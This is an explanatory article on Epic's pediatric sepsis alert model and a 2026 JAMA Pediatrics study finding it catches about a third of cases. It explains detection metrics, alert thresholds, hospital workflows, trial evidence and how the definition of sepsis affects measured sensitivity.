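# Epic's Pediatric Sepsis Model and the 2026 JAMA Pediatrics Study of Its Missed Cases

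## Sepsis in children and how a detection model is judged

Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of one or more organs that happens when the body's response to an infection harms its own tissues. It can start with an ordinary infection, such as pneumonia or a urinary infection, which in most children stays where it began and passes. In a few, inflammation spreads through the body, blood vessels widen and leak, and the organs get too little blood. The lungs, circulation, blood clotting or brain may then begin to fail. Doctors call failure of the circulation septic shock. They treat sepsis with antibiotics, fluid through a vein and, if blood pressure stays low, drugs that raise it.

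Epic, a maker of hospital record software, sells a model that scores a child's risk of sepsis from the medical record and raises an alert when the score is high. In October 2026 a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* found that the model catches only about a third of sepsis cases among children in emergency departments. How bad that is depends partly on how rare sepsis is among those children and partly on the score that triggers an alert.

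### How common and how deadly it is

The most recent US estimates come from the electronic health records of 3.9 million hospital stays by children and teenagers, excluding newborns. Sepsis occurred in 1.3% of the stays, and about 10% of the children who had it died. Nationwide, that comes to more than 18,000 cases and more than 1,800 deaths a year, according to *New U.S. Estimates of Sepsis in Kids Point to Urgent Need* (2026), from the Chicago hospital Lurie Children's. Neither the number of cases nor the death rate changed significantly between 2016 and 2022. For 2022, *SCCM 2026* (2026), from the clinical reference service epocrates, estimates 18,231 cases and 1,877 deaths.

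Only 0.7% of hospitalized children without sepsis died, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Nearly 1 in 5 pediatric hospital deaths involve sepsis*. Children with sepsis stayed in the hospital for an average of 24 days, compared with four days for all hospitalized children. Infants had the most sepsis and the highest death rate. About three in five cases involved septic shock, and 14% of those children died, compared with 4% of children who had sepsis without shock. Among children who survive sepsis in intensive care, 30–40% may have lasting health problems, according to ESICM's *The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines have just been released* (2026).

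The death rate depends on which children are counted. CIDRAP's *Study: Nearly 4% of publicly insured US kids with sepsis die* puts it well below 10% for that group. The national estimates use a newer definition of sepsis that yields fewer cases and a higher death rate than earlier definitions did.

The most useful national estimate for a detection model may be that in 72% of cases, sepsis began before the child entered the hospital. The emergency department is therefore often the first place where anyone could recognize it.

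### Why hours matter, and why sepsis is hard to see

An international panel of 68 experts revised the treatment guideline for children in March 2026, and Tissieres, Weiss and Kissoon (2026) summarize it in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign International Guidelines for the Management of Sepsis*. If doctors suspect septic shock, the panel recommends that they start antibiotics or similar drugs as soon as possible, ideally within one hour of recognizing sepsis. If sepsis is probable without shock, it suggests a rapid investigation first, and then treatment ideally within three hours of recognition. If doctors take four hours to recognize a child's sepsis and then give antibiotics within 40 minutes, they have still met the one-hour target. A sepsis model is supposed to shorten the delay before recognition.

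The panel rated its certainty in the evidence for both time limits as very low. It also found too little evidence to recommend systematic sepsis screening on top of a hospital's established protocols. Treating the wrong child can also do harm. One of the panel's few recommendations with high certainty is a warning against rapid fluid infusions for children who have sepsis but normal blood pressure, in health systems without intensive care. *Predicting pediatric sepsis* (Joseph and Kaplan, 2025) adds that spotting a child at risk helps only if the staff then monitor or treat the child differently. The argument for early detection is reasonable, but it isn't settled that more alerts mean fewer deaths.

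Early sepsis is hard to recognize because it looks like many milder illnesses. In the Children's Hospital Association article *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?*, Elizabeth Alpern, an emergency physician at Lurie Children's, calls sepsis "a needle in a haystack." Fever, a fast pulse, fast breathing and listlessness are common in any sick child. Fever and crying both raise the heart rate, and the normal range changes with age, so a pulse that would be alarming in a teenager can be ordinary in a baby. Children can also maintain their blood pressure until quite late. According to the same article, children who later develop organ failure often look stable when they arrive, and doctors sometimes admit them to an ordinary ward or even send them home.

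The data support Alpern. Even among previously healthy children who come in with a fever, fewer than 1% have sepsis, according to *Personalized decision-making through AI solutions in pediatric emergency medicine*. The share is smaller among all emergency visits. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports that two emergency departments of a large pediatric health system had 741 sepsis cases in 268,102 visits (0.28%) before the system introduced a commercial sepsis model, and 1,114 cases in 331,061 visits (0.34%) afterward. At a children's hospital in California, Ehwerhemuepha, Heyming and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of an early warning tool for sepsis and decompensation*, counted 1,585 patients who had sepsis or died in 537,837 emergency visits, or about 0.3%.

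The 0.3% rate in emergency departments is less than a quarter of the 1.3% rate among hospital stays. The ratio is rough because the studies did not all define sepsis in the same way, but the main reason for the gap is that most children who visit an emergency department go home, and those who stay are sicker. At 0.3%, staff see about 330 children for each one with sepsis.

### Epic's place in US hospitals

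Epic sells the software in which hospitals keep their electronic health records. At the end of 2025 it had 43.7% of the US market for acute care hospitals and 56.9% of the beds, according to KLAS Research figures reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. Oracle Health, its nearest rival, had 21.9% of hospitals. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, counts hospitals that report using at least one Epic product, and put the share at 48% (1,951 of 4,058) in 2024. A model inside Epic's software can draw on the vital signs, test results and orders that staff already enter, and show alerts on screens they already use. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's sepsis model for adults, according to company figures in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective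 Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, and more than 100 organizations still had the original.

### Four cells and the measures that come from them

Researchers judge a sepsis model by comparing its alerts with a reference standard, a rule for deciding after the fact which patients had sepsis. Each visit then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model alerted and whether the child had sepsis. The numbers here are invented, but the share of children with sepsis is realistic.

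| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 98,800 | 99,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of children with sepsis whom the model flags. Here it is 100 out of 300, or 33%, and the other 200 children are the missed cases. *Specificity* is the share of children without sepsis whom the model does not flag, which is 98,800 out of 99,700, or 99.1%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged children who have sepsis. Here it is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%, so nine in ten alerts are false alarms.

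The model has a specificity of 99.1%, but nine out of ten of its alerts are wrong because children without sepsis outnumber those with it by more than 300 to one. The group without sepsis is so large that wrongly flagging 0.9% of it produces 900 false positives. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity in a unit where 10% of patients had sepsis, its positive predictive value would be about 80%. A positive predictive value from one group of patients therefore does not carry over to a group in which sepsis is more or less common.

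Overall accuracy, the share of visits that the model classifies correctly, is close to useless here. The invented model is right in 98.9% of visits, but a program that never raised an alert would be right in 99.7%.

### Why a high AUROC can go with many missed cases

The four-cell table treats the model's output as a yes or a no. In practice the software computes a score, and someone has to choose the *threshold*, the score at or above which it raises an alert. Say that the invented model gives scores from 0 to 100 and that the table above used a threshold of 80. With lower thresholds the same model and the same children might give these results:

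| Threshold | Sepsis cases flagged, of 300 | Sensitivity | False alarms, of 99,700 | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 33% | 900 | 99.1% | 10% |
| 50 | 210 | 70% | 5,000 | 95.0% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 285 | 95% | 20,000 | 79.9% | 1.4% |

The model is the same in every row. Whoever sets the threshold chooses the balance between missed cases and false alarms.

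The usual measure that does not depend on the choice of threshold is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. The name refers to the curve made by plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 minus the specificity) at each threshold. The AUROC is the area under that curve.

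For the invented model the line runs from the corner where the model flags nobody, through the points for thresholds 80, 50 and 20, to the corner where it flags everybody. The area under each stretch is its width times the average sensitivity along it, and the sum is

0.0015 + 0.0212 + 0.1241 + 0.7794 ≈ 0.93.

By the usual standards 0.93 is excellent. Yet at a threshold of 80 this same model misses two thirds of the children with sepsis.

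These results are consistent because the AUROC measures how well the model ranks children, while an alert requires a score above a fixed threshold. The 110 children with sepsis who score from 50 to just under 80 each rank above 95% of the children without sepsis, which raises the AUROC, but none of them triggers an alert. The last term in the sum, 0.78 of the total 0.93, comes from thresholds below 20, at which the model would raise false alarms for more than a fifth of the children without sepsis. Most of the AUROC therefore comes from thresholds that would be of little use in an emergency department.

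Models built on real patients also flag many children who never develop sepsis. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) describes research models, separate from Epic's product, that estimate which children will develop sepsis within 48 hours. The researchers trained them on 1.6 million emergency visits and tested them on 719,298 later ones, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.94. For sepsis, the models' positive likelihood ratios ranged from 4.67 to 6.18, compared with about 4.7 for the invented model at a threshold of 20. This ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, and it shows how many times more likely a flag is in a child who will develop sepsis than in one who will not. Because so few children develop sepsis, a flag that raises a child's chance about fivefold still leaves it small. The Children's Hospital Association reported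 that, at the thresholds that caught most cases, staff would have had to evaluate 45 to 68 flagged children to find one who went on to develop sepsis.

Some researchers therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for how rare the disease is. The curve plots positive predictive value against sensitivity, and random guessing gives an area equal to the share of patients who have the disease. Joseph and Kaplan discuss a model for pediatric intensive care with an AUROC of 0.98 and a precision-recall area of 0.83, in a group where 8.1% of patients had sepsis. That area is a strong result, about ten times what guessing would give, but sepsis is more than 20 times as common in that group as among emergency visits, which makes false alarms far easier to avoid.

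At MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second model for adults, which computed a score every 15 minutes, by checking whether sepsis followed each score within four hours. The model ranked the scores well, with an AUROC of 0.86, but only 37% of the scores that came within four hours of sepsis reached the threshold. Because each patient gets many scores, the same threshold still flagged 60% of the patients with sepsis at some point before it set in. The researchers had chosen each health system's threshold to flag that 60%, and the thresholds ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A single threshold of 30 would have caught more than 60% of the cases at Emory and fewer than 60% at Michigan.

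## What the October 2026 study tested and found

The main finding of the *JAMA Pediatrics* study was that Epic's model had a sensitivity of about one third, so it missed about two children with sepsis for each one it detected. Sensitivity was even lower among Black children and children under five.

The two emergency departments in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* had 1,114 sepsis cases in about three years or less. A model with a sensitivity of one third would flag about 370 of them and miss about 740.

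The 2026 study is easy to confuse with two earlier ones. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* appeared in the same journal a year earlier, but it concerns new research models, not Epic's. The other, a 2021 University of Michigan study, found that Epic's model for adults missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, a result Epic disputed, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The matching fraction in the 2026 study is a coincidence, since the software and the patients were different.

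### How much a sensitivity of one third reveals

Sensitivity alone doesn't show whether a model ranks children badly or ranks them well but has a high threshold. A program that flagged a third of children at random would catch about a third of the sepsis cases, the same share as the invented model in the first table. Over the 331,061 visits to the two departments above, the random program would raise about 110,000 false alarms, while the invented model, at its false alarm rate, would raise only about 3,000. A hospital gains much from lowering the threshold only if the model ranks children well.

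The objection that the result is due to chance is weaker. The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many children with sepsis a study includes, not on how many healthy children it includes. If a model flags 100 of 300 sepsis cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 28% to 39%. If it flags 20 of 60, the interval widens to roughly 23% to 46%, which is still below half. So even a fairly small study that found a sensitivity of one-third would be strong evidence that the model doesn't catch most cases, at least at the same threshold and in similar patients. Comparisons by race or age are less precise because each group contains only some of the cases.

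### Missed by the model, or missed by the staff

In a sensitivity calculation, a child counts as missed if the software raises no alert, even if a doctor recognized sepsis on sight. Doctors recognize many of these children as seriously ill without a model. *Early clinical evaluation* describes two emergency departments where, before the hospitals introduced any alert, 646 of the 741 children with sepsis (87%) went from the department to intensive care and the average time to a first antibiotic was 112 minutes. The 2026 result therefore does not mean that two thirds of children with sepsis go untreated.

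This doesn't show that the model is useful, though. Its overall sensitivity doesn't measure how many of the children it flags the staff would otherwise recognize late or miss. If most of them already look very ill, the alerts add little. A model with the same sensitivity could be worth having if it caught the less obvious cases.

Letting staff see the alerts during a test can also make the model's sensitivity look lower or higher than it is. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ failure, the child won't meet a reference standard for sepsis that requires organ failure. The alert then counts as a false alarm, which lowers the measured sensitivity. But an alert can also prompt blood tests and antibiotics, and studies often use such orders as evidence of a suspected infection. Flagged children then become more likely to meet the definition of sepsis than equally sick children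 without a flag, which raises the measured sensitivity. A silent test, in which the software computes scores but shows them to nobody, avoids both problems.

*Early clinical evaluation* tested a model whose alerts reached staff during care. When a child's score passed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse's work and prompted the staff to call a sepsis huddle, a quick meeting about whether to treat. Using definitions that accounted for the threshold and the timing of the alerts, the researchers found that the model performed substantially worse than the vendor's own figures. They said published figures are hard to carry over to a new hospital because of local workflows, documentation habits and patient populations. The study's abstract does not name the vendor, so the result cannot be counted as evidence about Epic's model. It does show that a commercial sepsis model for children can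 fall well short of its advertised performance even in a health system that has adapted it to its own emergency departments.

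## How the model turns a medical record into an alert

Before a nurse sees a sepsis alert, someone has to examine the child and enter the findings, the software has to calculate a score from those entries, the score has to reach the threshold, and the hospital's settings have to allow the alert to appear. If any of these steps fails, the nurse sees no alert, and the sensitivity figure alone doesn't show which step failed.

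### The entries behind the score

When a child arrives, the record may already hold diagnoses and prescriptions from earlier hospital visits. A triage nurse then adds the reason for the visit, temperature, pulse, breathing rate and usually an oxygen reading. Blood results come later, and only if a clinician orders the tests. The earliest scores therefore depend on a few measurements, several of which fever or crying can distort.

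Epic's model is proprietary, so much of what outsiders know about its inputs comes from hospitals. Epic's *68 Minutes Sooner* (2018) describes a scoring system that Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio built in Epic's software. The system used signs in the child's chart, such as high fever, a fast pulse or low blood pressure. According to Epic, the hospital could then identify sepsis an average of 68 minutes earlier than it had by manual evaluation.

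Children's Healthcare of Atlanta's *Epic (Nationwide) Sepsis Screening Tool* (2025) describes a score that the software computes from vital signs, physical assessments and laboratory results within a four-hour period. The name suggests that this tool descends from the one in Ohio. Scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, which suggests that each abnormal finding adds a fixed number of points. It is unclear whether the October 2026 study tested this tool or a different version.

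An alert tool that counts only recent entries can miss a case even when every finding is in the record. For example, an invented tool gives 1 point for fever, 2 for a fast pulse, 2 for slow capillary refill (skin that stays pale for several seconds after being pressed) and 2 for high lactate (a blood result that can mean the tissues are short of oxygen). It counts only entries from the past four hours and raises an alert at 6 points. A child arrives at 18:00 with a fever and a fast pulse, and at 19:30 a nurse finds slow capillary refill, which brings the score to 5.

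| What happens next | Points that count | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| A high lactate result arrives at 21:00 | 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 | At 21:00 |
| The same, but the nurse enters the capillary refill only at 21:30 | 5 at 21:00, then 7 | At 21:30 |
| Nobody orders a lactate test | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | None |
| The child goes home at 20:00 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | None |
| The lactate result arrives at 22:15, and nobody has repeated the vital signs | 2 + 2 = 4 | None |

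The child is equally ill in every row. In the last row, staff have entered all four abnormal findings, but the fever and the pulse are more than four hours old when the lactate result comes in. This would happen more often in crowded departments, where children wait a long time between checks.

Real tools have similar weak points. At the University of Michigan's children's hospital, the intensive care alert adds points for changes such as a heart rate at least 20% above or below the child's baseline, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*. That rule needs an earlier measurement, which a child who has just arrived at an emergency department may not have. The alert also depends on a nurse or respiratory therapist entering and verifying the vital signs. *Localized surface plasmon resonance-based point-of-care testing for pediatric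 sepsis* notes that about 22% of alerts from another record-based screening tool came more than an hour after triage.

### Training and rescoring

A points system needs no training data, because experts can decide how many points each sign is worth. For a trained model, developers mark the sepsis cases in past records, and a learning algorithm uses those records to adjust the weight of each input until high scores go mostly to the sepsis cases.

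The available details about training at Epic concern its original model for adults. Aquino reports in the pathology magazine *CAP Today* that Epic examined 350 data elements in more than 400,000 patient encounters at three hospital sites. Those figures can't be assumed to apply to the pediatric model, which may have been trained on far fewer sepsis cases or may not be a trained model at all. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* names the algorithms it used, which were ridge regression (a weighted sum of the inputs that keeps the weights small) and gradient tree boosting (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before). It also lists the patients it excluded, including babies under two months and children with injuries, so a hospital can tell that it shouldn't rely on those models for newborns. Outsiders depend on Epic or its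 customers for such details about Epic's model.

The choice of training hospitals matters because a model's weights reflect how those hospitals record data as well as which patients they treat. Suppose that nurses at the training hospitals recorded capillary refill for every child, while nurses elsewhere record it only for children who look ill. A blank field elsewhere would then suggest that the child looked well, which it did not in the training data, so weights that worked in one place may fail in the other. Epic acknowledges part of this problem in *For Clinicians, by Clinicians*, which tells customers that predictive models need "analysis and tuning" in each setting and describes a tool that health systems can use to check how well Epic's original sepsis model identifies cases among their own patients.

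Models also differ in how often they recalculate the score. Epic's second model for adults does so every 15 minutes. The models in *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025), a trial at Children's Hospital Colorado, used the data available at arrival and again after two hours, so a child who worsened in the third hour would get no new score. Frequent rescoring helps only if the chart contains new data. If nobody updates the chart for two hours, a model that runs every 15 minutes produces eight more scores from the same vital signs.

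### From a score to an alert

Children's Healthcare of Atlanta had run its Epic tool in the background since 2019, collecting scores and considering how it might use them. Its results come to 351 children with sepsis:

| Score at or above | Sepsis cases, of 351 | Sensitivity | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | 86.0% | 67,747 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 268 | 76.4% | 27,572 | 1.0% |
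| 6 | 154 | 43.9% | 3,681 | 4.0% |
| 7 | 126 | 35.9% | 2,100 | 5.7% |
| 8 | 71 | 20.2% | 502 | 12.4% |

The suggested threshold was 6. Atlanta chose 8, which spared staff most of the false alarms and cut the sensitivity from 44% to 20%.

At a threshold of 8, the tool missed 280 of the 351 children. Of these, 83 scored 6 or 7 and would have triggered an alert at the suggested setting. Another 148 scored between 1 and 5. The remaining 49 scored 0, either because staff had not entered the abnormal findings or because the children had none that the tool counts. No threshold could have caught them without flagging every child in the department. The hospital's choice of threshold therefore accounts for fewer than a third of the missed cases, and the other children scored too low to trigger an alert even at the suggested setting.

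The 36% sensitivity at a score of 7 comes from a customer's own figures for an Epic pediatric tool, and it makes the October 2026 study's finding of about one third unsurprising. The similarity isn't evidence that the study used the same tool or threshold.

A score above the threshold may still not produce an alert. During a three-week trial in January and February 2022, the Atlanta team found that many alerts went off for children in the trauma room, where staff were already handling a medical emergency. The team decided to switch off the alert there, which is sensible but complicates later measurement. Children in that room whose scores pass the threshold are detected cases if researchers count scores, but missed cases if they count alerts that appeared on a screen. The team also noted a case or two in which the letter "s" was on the department's board but the alert never fired.

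Hospitals also deliberately limit which scores trigger alerts. *Alert to Action* reports that Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, sorted the patients scored by Epic's original model into four risk levels, and only the top two triggered an interrupting pop-up alert. Medium-risk patients had a score in their record but no pop-up.

### Who sees the alert, and what they must do

In the emergency department, a nurse often gets the alert, because many alerts appear only when someone opens the patient's chart, and nurses open charts more often than doctors do. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a study of a model for adults, notes that an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and never see such an alert. In the hospitals studied, the nurse decided whether to involve the doctor, and did so for about 55% of alerts. That step filters out false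 alarms, but it can also filter out true cases.

In Atlanta, nurses and doctors were supposed to huddle after an alert, classify the child as red, yellow or green, and follow the guideline for that color. Outside the trauma room, 14 of 17 alerts in the three-week trial (82%) led to a recorded huddle, just above the hospital's goal of 80%. Some huddles were not recorded, so the true share may be higher. The team also planned to review children treated for sepsis before the alert appeared, to help judge whether alerts came in time to be useful.

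Michigan's designers deliberately made the first alert oversensitive and added a second screen, which staff complete before they call a huddle. *Sepsis prediction in hospitalized children* describes how the Lurie Children's team that built an alert for ordinary wards tested the huddle in simulations before launch, then tracked how often staff complied and how many alerts they received. These teams put much of their effort into what happens after the score. That affects how to read any study of results, because a mediocre model with a well-run huddle could help patients more than a good model whose huddle is neglected. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a study tests the model together with its workflow: who receives the output, what it prompts them to do, and how that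 fits with the care they already give.

### Care before and after a commercial alert

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* examined the routine use of a commercial alert in two emergency departments from January 2021 to April 2024. The researchers found that the model was less accurate than the vendor's figures indicated. They also compared the care of children with sepsis before and after the alert went live.

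| | Before the alert | After the alert | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 268,102 | 331,061 | |
| Sepsis cases | 741 (0.28%) | 1,114 (0.34%) | |
| Mean time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes | P = 0.05 |
| Time to first rapid dose of fluid | | 16.7 minutes shorter | P = 0.03 |
| Deaths within 30 days | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) | Not significant |
| Admissions from the department to intensive care | 646 (87%) | 941 (84%) | Not significant |
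| Days free of intensive care | 6 | 5 | Not significant |

Treatment got somewhat faster. The 95% confidence interval for antibiotics runs from 19.1 minutes faster to 0.1 minutes slower, which barely includes zero. The interval for fluids, from 31.8 to 1.5 minutes faster, narrowly excludes it. The change in fluids was the only clear result among the five measures of care and outcome. Even if the alert had done nothing, there would be a 23% chance of at least one significant result among the five, assuming the measures were independent.

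The death rate fell from 6.1% to 4.7%, but the numbers are small, so the size and direction of the change are uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 3.5 percentage points fewer deaths to 0.7 points more. The number of days free of intensive care also fell, which is a worse result, since researchers usually count days on which a patient is alive and out of intensive care.

Twelve of the 19 people who wrote *Early clinical evaluation* belong to the sepsis team at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, according to the DAISY Foundation's *Sepsis Early Recognition at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta* (2025), an award citation for nurses. This strongly suggests that the study took place there, but it doesn't establish that the commercial model was Epic's or that the accuracy figures in Atlanta's slides describe the same software.

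### Why a before-and-after comparison can't credit the alert

A comparison of two periods can show that care changed, but other things besides the alert may have differed between them. Kosmidis and colleagues excluded uncontrolled before-and-after studies from their review because such studies have no group that shows what would have happened without the new tool.

One rival explanation is the rest of the sepsis program. According to the DAISY Foundation, the Atlanta team tested its huddle plan in simulations, had frontline nurses teach and monitor the huddles, met weekly to adjust the process and kept compliance above 90%. According to the foundation's award citation, the huddles cut the average time to antibiotics from 97 to 79 minutes and the time to fluids from 53 to 38 minutes. Among children whom staff recognized as septic in the emergency department, deaths due to sepsis fell from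 5.4% to 3.3%. But deaths also fell, from 17.9% to 8.6%, among children whom staff recognized as septic more than 72 hours after admission. An alert in the emergency department could hardly have helped these children. The figures come from an award citation and have no control group either, but they suggest that care was improving across the hospital for reasons other than the alert.

If a model flags only a third of the children with sepsis, and only those children get faster treatment, they must be treated about 50 minutes faster on average to produce an average reduction of 16.7 minutes across all cases. That is possible, but a general improvement in how staff treat sepsis would explain the 16.7-minute average more easily, because it would also reach the unflagged children.

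The patients may also have differed between the two periods. The earlier period began in January 2021, during the pandemic, when the mix of childhood infections was unusual. The share of visits with sepsis rose by 22% after the alert went live. More children may truly have been septic, or the alerts may have led staff to test and treat more children, which would have added milder cases to the count. Those cases would lower the death rate even if the alert saved no one. If sepsis had stayed as common as before, the later period would have had about 915 cases instead of 1,114. If the roughly 200 extra children were all mild cases who survived, the death rate among the other 915 was 5.7%, and most of the apparent improvement disappears. Deaths among children with sepsis fell only slightly, from 16.8 to 15.7 per 100,000 emergency visits.

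The alert may well have helped some children by getting them treated sooner, but the study can't separate its effect from those of the other changes, such as the huddles and training. A hospital that bought the same model without the huddles and training would have no reason to expect the same gains.

### What a randomized trial found

*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* reports the Colorado trial, which was designed to make that separation. The trial used a stepped-wedge design in four pediatric emergency departments. Every department began without the alert and switched it on at a randomly assigned time, over five periods of ten weeks. Between the first switch and the last, some departments had the alert while others did not, so a bad flu season or a general improvement in care would affect both groups.

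The hospital and the University of Colorado developed the models behind the alert, so the study did not test Epic's product. The models were designed to identify children who did not yet have septic shock but were at high risk of it. Of 200,354 visits between March 2022 and March 2023, the researchers analyzed 1,331 with concern for sepsis, 979 with the alert on and 352 without it.

With the alert, 39.0% of the children received both an antibiotic and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of the first suspicion of sepsis, compared with 38.9% without it. The researchers also found no difference in how quickly children got antibiotics or in how many went on to septic shock with low blood pressure.

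This doesn't prove that alerts are useless, for two reasons. First, the estimates are imprecise. For shock, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.53 to 2.46, so the alert could have nearly halved the odds or more than doubled them. Second, the main outcome was timed from when someone suspected sepsis. If an alert led a doctor to suspect sepsis 40 minutes sooner, and treatment followed at the usual pace, the child would have benefited but the main outcome would have stayed the same. The shock result doesn't have this flaw, but it is less precise than the main result.

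Bajaj and Scott, two of the researchers, offer another explanation in CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI* (2025). The four departments had run an active sepsis program for ten years and had good triage, so there may have been little left for an alert to improve. They think a tool like theirs should be a lower priority in similar hospitals but might do more in places without organized triage. They also describe their trial as the only randomized one of any pediatric sepsis diagnostic tool. If such tools do help more where existing care is weaker, trials are least likely to find a benefit at the large children's hospitals best able to run them.

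Results look more favorable in studies not specific to children. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies with 19,580 patients, in which sepsis alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death and faster treatment. Kshatri also cites a separate review that found varied accuracy and inconsistent effects on care. The associations in the meta-analysis are open to the same doubts as the comparison above wherever the underlying studies lacked a proper control group. Sepsis is also so rare among children in emergency departments that making an alert work for them is much harder than for adults.

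Clinicians in Colorado liked their alert anyway. It fired rarely and did not disrupt their work, and the departments were still using it six months after the trial ended. Bajaj and Scott report that clinicians saw it as a safety net that might one day prevent a catastrophic miss. A trial with 1,331 patients is too small to show whether they are right, because preventing one such miss in tens of thousands of visits would not show up in its averages.

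## How the definition of sepsis changes the result

No single test proves that a child has sepsis, so researchers have to choose a reference standard. If they choose a different one, a model's sensitivity can change even though the software raised the same alerts.

Suppose a model alerts for 100 children in a year, and two research teams then search the same records. One team uses a broad rule and lists 120 children with sepsis. The other uses a strict rule and lists 60. Forty-five children are on both lists.

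| | Children | Alerted |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 45 | 30 |
| On the broad list only | 75 | 12 |
| On the strict list only | 15 | 3 |
| On neither list | All others | 55 |

By the broad list, the model caught 42 of 120 cases, or 35%. By the strict list, it caught 33 of 60, or 55%. The positive predictive value falls from 42% to 33% under the strict list, because fewer of the 100 alerted children are on it. Depending on the list, a team could correctly calculate that the model misses about two thirds of cases or that it catches most of them. The difference comes mostly from 63 children whom the model missed and who are only on the broad list. They may have had a fever and a fast pulse and gone home well, or been very ill in a way that the strict definition does not count.

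### The 2005 and 2024 criteria

For almost two decades, the usual definition of sepsis in children was the 2005 consensus definition, which experts based on clinical opinion. Under it, a child has sepsis if doctors suspect or confirm an infection and the child has systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), meaning that at least two of four findings are abnormal: temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. At least one of the abnormal findings must be temperature or white cell count. A toddler with a viral infection, a fever and a fast pulse can qualify. The 2005 definition reserved "severe sepsis" for children whose organs were also failing.

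In *International Consensus Criteria for Pediatric Sepsis and Septic Shock*, Schlapbach, Watson and colleagues (2024) replaced the 2005 definition with the Phoenix criteria. They objected that the old definition included many mildly ill children and that SIRS did not reliably identify those at risk of a bad outcome. Their task force of 35 experts used records of more than 3 million hospital visits in five countries to find which measures of organ failure best predicted death among children with suspected infection. "Suspected infection" meant that staff had given antibiotics or similar drugs and had tested for a microbe. Under these criteria, a child with suspected infection and at least 2 points on the Phoenix Sepsis Score has sepsis.

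| Organ system | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0–3 | Low blood oxygen despite breathing support; 2 or 3 points require a ventilator |
| Circulation | 0–6 | Up to 2 points each for drugs that support the circulation, high lactate, and low blood pressure for the child's age |
| Clotting | 0–2 | 1 point for each of four abnormal blood results, to a maximum of 2 |
| Brain | 0–2 | 1 point for a low level of consciousness, 2 if both pupils are fixed |

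A child with sepsis and at least 1 circulation point has septic shock. Fever, a fast pulse and fast breathing earn nothing.

The 2-point cutoff separates higher-risk children from lower-risk ones well. At the US hospitals in the data, 10,243 of 144,379 children with suspected infection (7.1%) reached 2 points within 24 hours of arrival, and 7.1% of those children died. About 0.2% of the others died, but that group was so large that it included 323 of the 1,049 deaths.

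When researchers calculate the score from records, they count any test that nobody ordered as normal. A child on antibiotics with a lactate of 6 mmol/L (1 point) and slightly slow clotting (1 point) meets the definition of septic shock if both results are in the record. If nobody orders the clotting test, the same child has only 1 point and does not meet the definition of sepsis. A missing test can also keep a detection model's score low, so that the child gets no alert. Because the child is not on the list of cases either, the missing alert does not count as a miss, and the model's measured sensitivity is too high.

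The result also depends on which organs the definition counts. Rodriguez and Deep (2024), in *Phoenix criteria for sepsis*, object that the main score leaves out the kidneys and the liver. The task force tested an eight-organ version that included both, and it predicted death about equally well. That is a fair reason to prefer the shorter score, but a child whose infection has damaged only the kidneys scores 0 on it.

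Teams that adopt the same criteria can still produce different lists of cases if they code the criteria differently. According to *phoenix*, a paper on software that calculates the score, the task force had to black out much of its published code to protect the privacy of patients and hospitals, which made the code hard to reuse. The software is meant to let every team calculate the score the same way.

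### Lists built from treatment and billing codes

Some studies count the children whom doctors treated for sepsis. The criteria might be intravenous antibiotics plus a rapid dose of fluid, or antibiotics plus a senior doctor's judgment that the child had sepsis. These cases are easy to identify and reflect what doctors believed at the time. However, a child whose sepsis every doctor overlooked is left out of the study's counts of both caught and missed cases, even though an alert would have been most valuable for that child.

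*When Fever Hides Fire* (Abdulrahman, Abdalmagid and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 13 studies on recognizing sepsis in children, includes a study that tested one alert against two definitions of sepsis. The alert ran in an intensive care unit, and its first stage used temperature and blood cultures. It caught 92.5% of episodes defined by either severe sepsis or a clinician's intention to treat sepsis, but 73.3% of episodes of severe sepsis that reviewers confirmed from the charts. The first figure is higher partly because doctors who intend to treat sepsis usually order a blood culture, which helps trigger the alert.

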